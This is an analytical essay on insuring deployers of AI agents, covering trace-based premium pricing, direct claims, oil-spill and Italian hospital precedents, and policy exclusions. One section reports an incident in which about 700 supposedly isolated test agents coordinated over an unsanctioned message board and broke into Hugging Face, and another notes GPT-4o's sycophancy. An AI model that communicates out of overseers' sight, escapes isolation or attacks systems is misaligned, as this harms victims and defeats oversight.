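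Harbor argues that an insurer that pays for losses has a strong incentive to make its measurements rigorous and its controls work. Direct claims are supposed to strengthen that incentive, but Harbor expects to act on it without them. The announcement contains no figures on actions blocked or losses avoided. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor wants to cover the remaining risk with its own money. Two losses the size of the traders' $5 million loss would use up all the funding it has announced, so it would need backing from a reinsurer or another insurer to offer much cover.

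A company that vets an AI agent's every action takes over far more of the deployer's safety work than one that inspects once a year. If that company carelessly approved a deletion, victims might find it easier to show that the deployer had relied on its vetting, which could strengthen a negligent-oversight claim.

### From an agent's record to a premium

To price the risk of an AI agent, an insurer has to estimate the expected cost of the agent's actions. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. Their method scores each action in a trace, the record of what an agent did during a task. It then uses the scores to estimate the chance of a claim and combines that estimate with information about the customer and the policy.

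An action's score depends mainly on whether anyone can undo it. Reading a file scores 0 for irreversibility, deleting something the customer can restore scores 0.70, and deleting it permanently scores 1.00. The method multiplies this number by a weighted sum of four other measures: how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it acted, and how easily an investigator could show that the action caused the loss. An action that scores 0 for irreversibility therefore adds no measured risk, however often the agent repeats it. Separate backups would cut the score of the traders' deletion by 30 per cent, which gives an insurer a specific reason to offer a discount for them.

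The expected claim is

*p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

where *p* is the probability of a claim and *v* is a discount for weak evidence that the agent caused the loss. The customer bears a share *ρ*. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible and *C* is the policy limit. E means the average over possible losses. The insurer then sets the premium at

(1 + *θ*) × expected claim + *λ* × average claim in the worst 5 per cent of outcomes

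where *θ* is a margin for costs and profit, and *λ* sets how much extra the insurer charges for rare, large losses.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that repairs some date-handling code and then updates a live customer database. Six of its ten actions only read files. The risky one, which scores 0.621, is the database update, because it overwrites real records without a trial run. The whole trace has a 22.1 per cent chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324, which adds to the expected loss a 5 per cent margin, about $5,500 for rare large losses and a $50 fee.

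Nobody would pay 42 per cent of the amount at stake to insure a single task. A sensible customer would do the trial run instead, and the method would have stopped the agent before the update because the estimate had passed a 15 per cent threshold. But the estimate depends heavily on how the risks of individual actions are combined. The worked example gives extra weight to the single riskiest action, whereas the loss model in the same paper averages the riskiest fifth. For these ten actions, that average is about 13 per cent, so the agent would have gone ahead.

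In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, an insurer that charged every customer of an AI product the same price was wrong by an average of $17,700 a task. When the insurer used traces and customer details, the average error fell to $569. However, the simulation generated each trace from the same hidden probability of failure that the insurer was trying to estimate, with some random variation, so the traces were bound to be informative.

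The results were much weaker when Xu and colleagues tested the risk score on 5,000 real records of agents doing programming tasks. Given one task that failed and one that succeeded, the score would pick out the failure about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. A more complex model reached 68 per cent, but an insurer would struggle to explain its results to a customer. A score this weak might help decide which actions to review, but it would be an unreliable basis for charging one customer several times as much as another.

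The method was more useful for deciding when to intervene. On 1,000 real programming traces, sending 18.8 per cent of tasks for review cut the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases by 72 per cent, to about $3,100. A simpler rule that flagged every use of a dangerous tool sent 25.7 per cent of tasks for review and left that average at about $5,000. No agent was actually stopped; the researchers estimated the losses and assumed how much of each loss a review would prevent. Experts accepted 295 of 300 of the method's labels unchanged, which suggests its rules are reasonable but does not confirm the dollar amounts. Those amounts came from public incidents because insurers do not yet have a body of settled claims to work from.

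Accurate premiums did not reduce large losses in this study because the model was built so that customers, unlike Michigan's tank owners, do not become more careful when the price rises. The study does show why an insurer might want to intervene as well as charge a premium, because some customers will keep a risky agent however high the premium is, and a premium cannot stop an action already under way.

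The method is also limited by design to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions, since an insurer can learn little from past traces if an agent's future work may be completely different. An agent that only removes duplicates would qualify, but the score would flag the traders' deletion simply because it was a deletion, whether or not the records were genuine. A firm whose agent deletes things all day would get constant warnings, and its staff might start approving them without looking.

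### Why deployers are missing from the data

Publicly recorded incidents of AI harm rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). These are counts, but an insurer needs a rate. Incidents rose 55 per cent in 2025 while business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled, so incidents per dollar spent may well have fallen. The comparison is rough because the incident count includes many kinds of AI that businesses did not buy.

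*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which firms that use AI hardly appear. People usually make deepfakes by misusing a tool, and copyright lawsuits over training data are usually against the company that built the model. Insurers can't learn much from either about how often a five-person firm's agent will make a mistake such as deleting the wrong archive.

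Deployers may be missing from incident databases because of how researchers collect incidents, rather than because deployers rarely cause harm. The main databases rely on news reports, and *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) warns that they do not capture the repairs that organisations make in private. If the traders complained to the client, and the client quietly compensated them and dismissed the deployer, no journalist would hear about it, and the deployer might not tell its insurer either.

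Court records have different gaps. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared an incident database with opinions from American federal courts. About 26 per cent of the incidents concerned AI systems' safety, failures and limitations, a category with no clear counterpart in the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up nearly 15 per cent of incidents, but similar subjects made up less than 5 per cent of the opinions. Lawsuits are in one way the better guide to insurers' costs, because insurers pay for legal liability. But most disputes settle before a judge writes an opinion, and someone suing over lost invoices might go to a state court or describe the problem as bad service without mentioning AI.

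Insurers' claims files could eventually fill these gaps. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers combine policyholder data with public reports in a shared database, and that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents. They also propose a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme modelled on NASA's aviation scheme. Direct claims would bring insurers more reports of harm by deployers, but an insurer with a few dozen such claims would still know very little unless other insurers shared theirs.

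### Oversight that exists without direct claims

Insurers and their partners already do some of the five things that would count as overseeing a deployer. The table shows where a direct claim might add to that oversight.

| Form of oversight | What happens now | Likely effect of a direct claim |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting before cover | AIUC tests agents thoroughly, while ordinary insurers may not ask about them | Little for certified companies, more for ordinary insurers |
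| Monitoring during the policy | AIUC-1 requires quarterly tests, and Harbor offers continuous checks | More checks on small deployers |
| Pricing precautions | Researchers have a method, but insurers have published little about discounts | Larger discounts, if insurers can measure the risk |
| Limiting what agents do | AIUC-1 requires safeguards, and Harbor offers to block actions | More actions worth stopping for review |
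| Ending cover | Insurers can decline to renew | Uncertain |

Companies that sell AI agents have a commercial reason to accept inspection. Schellman says large customers increasingly ask suppliers how they govern AI, and Zeltser thinks such requests are the clearest reason to get an AIUC-1 certificate. A direct claim would add little to this pressure, but it would matter more for a deployer whose customers never ask, such as the small firm in the deletion example.

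The step most likely to change is checking the insured firm's agent between the sale of the policy and its renewal. Xu and colleagues put the cost of reviewing a risky action at $80 for a software company, and under their rule the insurer reviews the action only if it expects to save more than that on claims. Suppose a review would prevent an average of $100 in losses that the deployer would owe and the policy would cover. An insurer that pays 70 per cent of such losses would save $70 by reviewing the action, so it lets the agent proceed without a review. If direct claims raised that share to 95 per cent, the insurer would save $95 and have the action reviewed.

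This assumes that the insurer, or a managing agent that shares its losses, pays for the review and has access to the agent. An ordinary cyber insurer has no access to the AI agent and often does not know it exists. Direct claims would give that insurer a reason to ask about AI agents on its next renewal form, but also a reason to exclude them from coverage altogether, which is cheaper than learning to supervise them.

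## How insurers avoid a role they do not want

A direct claim gives victims only what the policy covers, so an insurer that does not want to supervise AI agents can cover less. It can refuse to insure firms that use agents, exclude what agents do, or set a low limit for AI losses. It can also keep selling ordinary insurance while another company provides the guarantee that victims can sue on. Shipowners' insurers chose this last option in 1994, specifically to avoid direct claims.

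### Oil spills and the insurers who stayed away

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised the amount shipowners could owe for a spill in American waters and widened the range of damage they had to pay for. Most ships above 300 gross tons needed a certificate from the US Coast Guard showing that the operator could pay. An operator without enough assets in the United States generally needed a guarantor. Victims could claim directly from the guarantor, and the Coast Guard's rules did not let the guarantor use the shipowner's lies about the ship as a defense. From 28 December 1994, a tanker without the new evidence of ability to pay risked detention and fines of up to $25,000 a day under each of two laws.

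Protection and indemnity clubs, which are mutuals owned by the shipowners they cover, already insured most shipowners against spills. A club covered a tanker for up to $500 million of pollution, and many owners bought another $200 million. The clubs had supported certificates under an earlier American law with lower limits, but they refused to do so under the new one. West of England's *OPA 90* (1994), a notice from one of the clubs, told members that the club's board would not "submit to direct action by pollution claimants".

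The clubs took care to avoid this role. West of England's legal advisers worried that if the club merely confirmed a ship's membership to another guarantor, an American court might hold the club directly liable. The board agreed to issue limited letters, relying on written assurances from the Coast Guard. UK P&I Club's *Circular 2/95* (1995) advised members not to name the club's usual American representative as their agent for receiving court papers, in case that weakened the club's refusal.

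Shipping and government witnesses disagreed about the refusal at a congressional hearing in June 1996 (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility*, 1997). Chris Horrocks of the International Chamber of Shipping said that potentially unlimited liability would threaten the clubs' worldwide system. Daniel Sheehan of the Coast Guard had testified earlier that he understood this to be the clubs' main concern, but he thought the Act clearly protected guarantors from liability above their limit.

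Yet the same clubs accepted direct claims under the international convention on oil pollution, which 95 countries had ratified. None of the witnesses explained why. The convention caps an insurer's liability even when the shipowner has lost the right to a cap, but the American Act also capped what a guarantor owed. The clubs apparently did not trust American courts to apply that cap. Individual states could also set their own liability rules, and nobody yet knew how officials would value damage to nature. The most likely explanation is that the clubs objected more to unpredictable costs than to direct claims.

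Two Bermuda schemes filled the gap, First Line with guarantees of up to $300 million and Shoreline with guarantees of up to $395 million. First Line provided no insurance, so the shipowner had to repay whatever First Line paid a victim. Shoreline insured owners against some losses that their club refused to cover, but could demand repayment from an owner that had broken Shoreline's rules. Both required the shipowner to have club cover. In practice, the guarantor would lose money only if the club did not pay and the guarantor could not recover from the owner.

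The Coast Guard had estimated that certificates could cost the industry $450 million a year at worst. By 1996 they cost about $70 million. That was still close to the roughly $80 million the clubs reportedly charged tankers for the extra risk of American spills, and it bought much less cover. First Line's list price for a tanker started at $25,000 for each of its first twenty American port calls a year, or $500,000 in all. Prices then fell as competitors arrived. *Shoreline still free of claims* (Mulrenan, 1998) reports that premiums at Shoreline, which had never received a claim, dropped from $30.6 million to $12.7 million in a year even though it gained 475 members.

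None of the witnesses described a guarantor inspecting a ship. First Line rewarded one visible safety feature by giving double-hulled tankers a 15 per cent discount, but the 1990 Act was already phasing out single hulls. John Gallagher, who managed the response to many spills, said that the clubs kept paying for them and that no guarantor had shown any interest in the ones he handled. Horrocks had heard of one case in which somebody might call on a guarantee, and it was still in dispute. The Coast Guard carried out the inspections described at the hearing. Its inspectors reported that companies were maintaining their ships better, but the Act's higher liability and other safety rules could explain that without any contribution from guarantors.

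One American insurer, the Water Quality Insurance Syndicate, did accept the role. It insured many barges that did not belong to a club and also acted as their guarantor. After a barge spilled oil in Rhode Island in January 1996, the syndicate promptly paid for the clean-up and opened a claims office. Its president, Richard Hobbie, said it had raised premiums by roughly 600 to 700 per cent since the Act, an increase he linked mainly to the larger liabilities.

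Hobbie objected strongly to the loss of policy defences. An owner could pay $100 or $200 to insure a deck barge that turned out to be an oil barge, and the syndicate might then owe $10 million. It had already paid some small claims on misdescribed vessels and passed the cost on to its other customers. In theory, such an insurer should check vessels more carefully before covering them. Hobbie mentioned spreading the cost but not extra checks, although he was asking for the defences back and so had little reason to suggest ways to manage without them.

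The same split between insurer and guarantor could weaken a direct claim for AI agents. In the earlier audit example with a $1 million limit, cutting the risk by a quarter was worth $4,750 a year to an insurer that paid 95 per cent of valid losses. That insurer would buy a $4,000 automated check. If the ordinary insurer still pays only 70 per cent and a separate guarantor pays the next 25 per cent, the check would save the insurer $3,500 and the guarantor $1,250, so neither would buy it alone.

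A legislature could prevent this by requiring the guarantor to be the deployer's own insurer. But if Congress had done so for ships, the clubs' refusal might have kept many tankers out of American ports. Winthrop Wyman, whose company moved oil from large tankers to smaller ones, described a compromise the clubs had suggested. If an owner left its club or fell behind on premiums, the club would immediately tell the Coast Guard so that it could stop the ship. An AI insurer could similarly warn a deployer's client when the deployer's cover lapsed, so that the client could withdraw the agent's login.

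### Italian hospitals that insure themselves

Italy's medical liability law of 2017 gave patients a direct claim against the insurer of the hospital or doctor that had harmed them, but they could not use it until a decree took effect seven years later. According to CMS's *Medical Malpractice* (2024), the decree took effect on 16 March 2024 and gave insurers until 16 March 2026 to make their policies comply. It sets minimum limits, such as €5 million per claim for a facility that performs surgery. An insurer can refuse a patient's claim on a few listed grounds, including an unpaid premium or an activity the policy does not cover. Otherwise it must pay, then try to recover the money from the hospital or doctor it insures.

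Italian lawyers disagree about which patients could use the claim during those two years. CMS says it was available immediately. Muroni and Manni (2026), in *L'azione diretta nella responsabilità medico-sanitaria nel nuovo regime di assicurazione obbligatoria*, argue that it applies only to policies that already meet the new standards, because it is a substantive right tied to compulsory insurance. They criticise lower courts for treating it as merely procedural. Louisiana could take its direct claim away from recent victims because its courts considered the right procedural. But if the Italian argument is correct, a substantive right has a drawback too, since it may not reach policies written before the law changed.

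By then, many public hospitals no longer had an insurer to sue. *I rischi da responsabilità civile sanitaria in Italia (2010-2020)* (2021), a report by the Italian insurance regulator IVASS, counted 535 insured public health facilities in 2020, down from more than 1,400 in 2010. *Assicurazione e auto-ritenzione del rischio clinico* (Ferraro, 2026) gives the regulator's later figure of 462 for 2023. The law requires facilities to buy insurance or take equivalent measures, so a hospital can set money aside for claims instead. Public facilities put €466 million into these funds in 2022, almost twice what they paid insurers in premiums.

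Direct claims did not cause this fall. Nobody could bring one until after the date of the last figure, and roughly two-thirds of the fall had already happened when the law passed in 2017. In *Malpractice il grande caos*, which uses data from 2014, the Italian insurers' association ANIA said that proposals for compulsory cover went conspicuously against the existing trend. Expectations of the new right to claim directly might have influenced some decisions after 2017, but these totals can't show whether they did. The totals also don't distinguish hospitals that chose to leave from those that insurers turned away or priced out.

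Insurers stayed in part of the market while they waited for the decree. From 2017 to 2023, the number of insured private facilities rose by 148 per cent and the number of insured health workers by 61 per cent. Private facilities are much cheaper to cover. In 2023, an insured public facility averaged 6.2 claims of about €83,000 each, and a private one 0.32 claims of about €36,000. An insurer would therefore expect to pay about €514,000 a year for the public facility and €11,000 for the private one.

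A hospital that pays claims from its own fund still has reason to prevent injuries, perhaps more than an insured one does. But no outside company has money at stake in its safety, and a direct claim adds nothing for its patients, who can already sue the hospital. Insurers also stop learning what goes wrong there. They recorded 73 per cent fewer claims against public facilities in 2023 than in 2012, and Ferraro thinks this is probably because self-insured hospitals' claims no longer appear in insurers' accounts.

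Self-insurance works only if the hospital sets aside enough money. The decree published by MIMIT (2024), the business ministry, distinguishes a fund for the current year's risks from a reserve for claims that patients have already made. Hospitals need both because claims take so long to be paid. Between 2012 and 2023, insurers paid only 8.7 per cent of successful claims against public facilities in the year the patient made them, and reaching 90 per cent took about ten years. With delays this long, a hospital that sets aside too little may not find out for years.

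Evidence on how insurers have responded to the direct claim is not yet available. The regulator IVASS acknowledges serious problems with the quality of its medical liability data in *Documento di consultazione n. 5/2026* (2026) and proposes a simpler annual survey. Insurers often do not record the information it had requested. According to Forvis Mazars' *Documento di Consultazione N.5/2026* (2026), the first new survey will cover policies in force on 31 December 2026, and insurers would have until the end of April 2027 to reply. Unfortunately, IVASS also proposes to drop its questions about prospects and obstacles in the market, which might have revealed why insurers turn hospitals away.

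### Writing AI out of ordinary policies

American insurers are already excluding AI from policies, but not because of direct claims. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, published forms that exclude generative AI from general liability cover from January 2026. The broadest form excludes injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. A second excludes only harms such as defamation, and a third applies to products and completed work.

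*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", quotes the forms' definition of generative AI as a learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including text and code. The deployer's agent in the deletion example would almost certainly count if it ran on a language model, even though it was deleting content rather than creating it. But the ISO forms would cost the traders little, because a general liability policy probably would not have paid for lost invoices anyway.

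A wider exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley could hurt them more. It applies to professional liability insurance, which is the deployer's policy most likely to cover a mistake in its services, and to insurance for company directors. It excludes "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. CSIS points out that the insurer could invoke it if a claimant merely alleged that AI was involved. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes similar wording for claims that involve the insured's generative AI "in any way".

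Exclusions this broad can also remove cover for human mistakes. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer might refuse to pay. An insurer that wanted builders to use AI carefully would ask how they check the AI's estimates. The exclusion instead gives builders a reason to avoid AI or keep quiet about using it.

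State regulators have mostly allowed insurers to use these wordings. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI losses from business policies. Insurers that filed exclusions include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Tokio Marine. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

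The 80 per cent figure counts requests, not customers who have lost cover. An insurer with approval may add the exclusion but does not have to, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Rosanes reports a more detailed count by Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to builders. It found 4,078 state filings by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, of which 2,369 were in force. But one filing may apply to many policies or to hardly any.

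Every state except Minnesota had at least one such filing, including Wisconsin, which lets victims claim directly, and many states that do not. Insurers had little data on AI losses and could see lawsuits increasing, so they already had reasons to exclude AI, and direct claims would give them another.

Some people in the industry defend exclusions as a way to keep selling insurance. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, who helped write the forms, says in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that underwriters who could not exclude AI might "just walk away from the risk". For a builder who barely uses AI, a policy with the exclusion is better than no policy. In the same article, the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expects most kinds of policy to adopt some exclusion soon, but thinks customers' objections could limit the broadest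 ones. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Cover may return in separate policies, as it did for cyber attacks, but those policies may not require inspections. Testudo designed its AI policy for customers who lose cover through the new exclusions, and promised to sell it without "invasive, time-consuming audits". Beazley's underwriters, by contrast, now ask structured questions about how a customer governs AI before they offer cover. AXA XL covers companies that build or run their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT, so its policy could exclude a five-person deployer that rents its model from a developer.

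The deployer probably could not pass the loss to the developer either. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A deployer that spent $200 a month could recover at most $2,400 under such terms. An exclusion gives a deployer with plenty of money more reason to be careful, since it would pay for its agent's mistakes itself. But the small firm would go out of business, and the traders would lose most of their money.

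The next exclusions may be specific to AI agents. ISO confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting wording for agentic AI. If insurers add this wording to professional and cyber policies before any legislature creates a direct claim, the right to claim would apply to a shrinking amount of cover.

### Making insurers stay

Legislators can make it harder for insurers to leave the market in several ways, and each lets insurers keep a different amount of control over whom they cover and what they charge.

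| Remedy | Can the insurer refuse a deployer? | Can it set its own price? | Escape that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cover | Yes | Yes | Refuse to sell, or let another company give the guarantee |
| Duty to offer cover | Not if it sells related insurance | Yes, unless the law limits prices | Quote an absurd price, or stop selling the related insurance |
| Shared pool | The pool decides | The pool decides | Leave inspection to the other members |
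| Limits on self-insurance | Yes | Yes | None for the insurer, but large customers can set up their own insurers |

Compulsory cover obliges deployers to buy insurance but does not oblige insurers to offer it. It gives an insurer that is willing to supervise more leverage, because a deployer that needs a policy to operate must accept the insurer's conditions, as Michigan's tank owners had to. But if no insurer is willing, the legislature must either stop firms from using agents or accept a substitute.

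Oil tankers kept sailing in 1995 because substitute guarantors appeared within about six months of the Coast Guard's rule. They could offer guarantees fairly cheaply because the clubs still paid for ordinary spills. A guarantor for AI agents would have no such protection if the deployer's other policies excluded AI, so it would face the whole loss every time, rather than only in the rare case where another insurer refused to pay. Its guarantees would cost much more, but it would have a much better reason to inspect the agent.

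The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on nuclear power. CSIS objects that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. Bengio's proposal is more practical for the few companies that develop the most advanced models than for everyone who deploys an agent. For deployers, a legislature could require insurance only for agents with the riskiest powers, and only up to coverage limits that insurers already sell. It would also have to specify what the policy must cover, because otherwise a deployer could satisfy the law with a cheap policy that excluded AI.

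The law could instead require insurers to offer the cover. A company that sells professional liability insurance, for example, would have to offer its customers cover for AI agents too. California has required home insurers to offer earthquake cover since 1985. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, many of them restricted or stopped selling home insurance, and the state created a separate earthquake insurer to bring them back. If a duty to offer AI cover seemed risky enough, insurers might likewise stop selling professional liability insurance to firms that use agents.

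A duty to offer cover needs some control over price, since an insurer could otherwise avoid selling a $1 million policy by asking $900,000 a year for it. But price controls can remove the incentive that makes insurance useful for safety. In the earlier example about approvals, a deployer that kept human approval on cost the insurer $7,500 a year, and one that switched it off cost $35,000. If one in five switched it off and the law required a single price, the insurer would need $13,000 a year from each. That is $5,500 more than a careful deployer costs the insurer and $22,000 less than a careless one does, and a careless deployer could not lower its premium by switching approval back on.

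A narrower duty might work better. The law could require insurers to cover any deployer that met published conditions, such as keeping separate backups and logs that the insurer could read, and let insurers refuse or surcharge everyone else. Insurers could then no longer reject AI agents as a category. The conditions would need frequent revision, and an insurer could still make the application so slow that few deployers finished it.

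In a shared pool, several insurers each take part of every policy, so none has to risk a large amount on a customer it does not understand. But each insurer also has less reason to inspect. One with a 5 per cent share would gain only about $240 a year from the automated check that was worth $4,750 to an insurer holding the whole policy. The pool would therefore need its own inspectors, paid for by all its members, and it could also combine their claims records. Charging every deployer the same premium would repeat the mistake of Michigan's first tank fund.

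Deployers could also set up a mutual and insure one another. Many of the best examples of insurers improving safety are mutuals, but the shipowners' clubs were mutuals too, which may help explain why they refused direct claims. The other members would have had to pay any unexpected award by an American court. A mutual of AI deployers might be equally wary of guaranteeing payment for a member that had lied about its agent.

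A mutual can reassure its members by demanding security from each of them. OPAClub, a shipping scheme that never opened, planned to recover every payment from the shipowner responsible and to require a bank guarantee of at least $3.5 million from each tanker owner. It expected the other members to cover any shortfall. This kind of security lets a mutual accept direct claims with less risk to careful members. But a five-person deployer could not provide even a small fraction of that amount, so such a mutual would suit the firms that least need its help to pay their victims.

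Limits on self-insurance would keep large, well-run companies in the insurance market, where their premiums and claims records could help insurers learn. The limits would also remove an advantage that large companies have over smaller ones. Wyman said that his company, with revenue of about $50 million, paid more than $1 million for shipping guarantees in 1995, while a larger rival insured itself and did not have to raise its prices. But forcing a large company to buy insurance could make it less careful, because it would no longer bear the whole cost of its mistakes. The insurer would have to supervise it well just to offset that loss of care.

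A better rule might let a company insure itself if it set aside enough money and victims could reach that money. The rule would also have to deal with captives, which are insurers that a company sets up and owns. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them for some cyber risks. A victim with a direct claim against a captive would be suing a subsidiary of the company that caused the harm. That might speed up payment, but the captive's managers would answer to the company they were supposed to oversee.

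## Losses too large or too widespread for private insurance

Even an insurer that could not avoid covering AI agents would have no stake in damage above its policy limit, and a direct claim does not raise that limit. The limit therefore affects which precautions the insurer wants. Suppose it is $1 million. One safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $1 million deletion from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and another would remove a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a $500 million deletion. The second prevents far more harm, an average of $500,000 a year compared with $10,000, but it saves the insurer only $1,000 a year, while the first saves it $10,000. An insurer that could insist on only one would therefore choose the first.

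Higher policy limits would give the insurer more reason to prevent large losses, but it would also owe more if many customers had losses at once. That could easily happen, because many agents run on the same few models.

### One fault and a thousand claims

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss each year. Its claims will average $10 million a year. If the deployers' failures are independent, the total will stay fairly close to that. Between 7 and 13 deployers will have a loss in about three years out of four, and a year with more than 20 losses will occur less than once in 600 years.

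Suppose all 1,000 use the same model, and the only danger is a fault in that model that hits them all at once. Each still has a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in any year, and average claims are still $10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
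| Money needed to pay in a very bad year | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Part of that money not covered by average claims | $10 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital, if investors want 5 per cent for risking it | $500,000 | $49.5 million |
| Premium per deployer, before overheads | $10,500 | $59,500 |

The same average loss therefore costs more than five times as much to insure. If half of each deployer's risk came from its own mistakes and half from the shared fault, the insurer would still need about $1 billion, but once in 200 years instead of once in 100.

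An insurer that kept only $20 million would become insolvent when the shared fault occurred, and could pay victims about two cents for each dollar it owed them, even if they could sue it directly. The insurer would also have too little reason to prepare, because it could lose no more than its $20 million whether the fault caused $100 million of damage or $1 billion. An insurer can therefore be judgment-proof too, and Trout points out that regulators counter this by making insurers hold capital and by taking control when it runs low.

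The insurer can limit how many of its customers depend on one model, though it cannot repair the model itself. If it spread the 1,000 deployers evenly across three models that failed independently, one fault would cost about $333 million instead of $1 billion, though faults would occur about three times as often. This is hard to arrange because three companies supply the models for more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. They also note that each company offers several kinds of model, and that most developers of AI applications keep a second company's model in reserve. A reserve model helps when the main model stops working, but not when the main model is running normally and deletes the wrong records.

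A mild version of a shared fault occurred in 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable. It withdrew the update a week later because the model had become sycophantic and sometimes reinforced users' delusions.

Insurers have survived failures in ordinary software that hit many policyholders at once. Trout notes that the NotPetya cyber attack of 2017 caused about $3 billion of insured losses, but cyber insurers' claims that year were only 32.4 per cent of their premiums. CrowdStrike's faulty software update in 2024 caused between $400 million and $1.5 billion of insured losses, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums. These cases suggest that private insurers can absorb a shared failure costing a few billion dollars. But Trout also credits exclusions and low limits with protecting cyber insurers from the worst outcomes. The 32.4 per cent figure also leaves out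 some of the largest NotPetya claims, including Merck's, because they fell on property insurers.

AI insurers are protecting themselves in the same way. According to Trout and colleagues, these insurers exclude large failures of the companies that supply the models and keep coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues also recommend, for now, excluding losses that start with the model supplier. If a faulty model update caused the deletion, the traders could find that the policy did not cover it.

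A change in the law can also affect every policy at once. Unexpected legal changes contributed to the near-collapse of American liability insurance in the 1980s. If a legislature allowed direct claims under policies already sold, and insurers went from paying 70 per cent of valid losses to 95 per cent, their expected claims would rise by more than a third before they could adjust premiums. Applying the right only to new policies would avoid this but would leave some victims without it for a year.

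### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

The calculation for independent failures assumes that an insurer cannot predict one agent's behaviour from another's. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an institute that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents later joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had thought only one or two agents were involved, and that OpenAI accepted METR's figure.

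An insurer that had treated those 1,200 agents as separate risks would have been badly wrong. However, they all worked for one company, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a single research prototype, so the break-in does not show that agents belonging to hundreds of different deployers would work together. Trout and colleagues think few people could say whether they would, since they estimate that no more than fifty researchers worldwide work full-time on how groups of agents fail.

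If a deployer's agents carried out a similar attack, it would be unclear how many accidents had happened. Suppose 700 agents each did $10,000 of damage, $7 million in all, and the deployer's policy had a $1 million limit and a $50,000 deductible for each accident. If the attack counted as one accident, the insurer would pay the full $1 million. If it counted as 700, each loss would be smaller than the deductible and the insurer would pay nothing. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies specify when several losses count as one. A law on direct claims might have to do the same, because insurers could otherwise choose whichever definition cost them least.

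No deployer's insurer could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. Only OpenAI, or someone able to supervise OpenAI, could have done so.

### The nuclear precedent

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that insurers could supervise the companies that develop the most advanced models. Under his proposal, which is modeled on nuclear power, these developers alone would be strictly liable for AI catastrophes and for near misses that could easily have become catastrophes. The law would cap what each developer owed and require each to carry insurance.

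Power companies were reluctant to build reactors without insurance against a catastrophe, and insurers would not sell it. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required reactor operators to carry insurance, limited their liability and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers pooled their capital in what is now American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), so none of them had to bear the losses from a meltdown alone.

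ANI's staff nuclear engineers regularly inspect reactors, and ANI adds a surcharge to the premium based on what they find. Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with the government regulator's assessments, which suggests that ANI can distinguish well-run plants from badly run ones. Insurers also judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while the latest government-commissioned estimate was once in 20,000 years. In 1992, researchers compared both figures with actual accidents and found that the insurers' was closer.

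Good pricing did not prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a plant that ANI already insured. Trout acknowledges this, and says it is hard to know how many accidents there would have been without ANI. Safety improved more impressively afterwards, when the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its members' plants and a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to insure them. An operator must belong to INPO to buy a policy from NEIL, which uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums. When one operator ignored its warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the government regulator, and so forced out the operator's senior executives.

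NEIL insures operators mainly against damage to their own plants and the cost of shutdowns, so the industry's closest link between insurance and inspection has little to do with victims' claims, direct or otherwise. The government, which could take away operators' licences, also backed INPO, and operators feared that another accident would turn the public against all of them.

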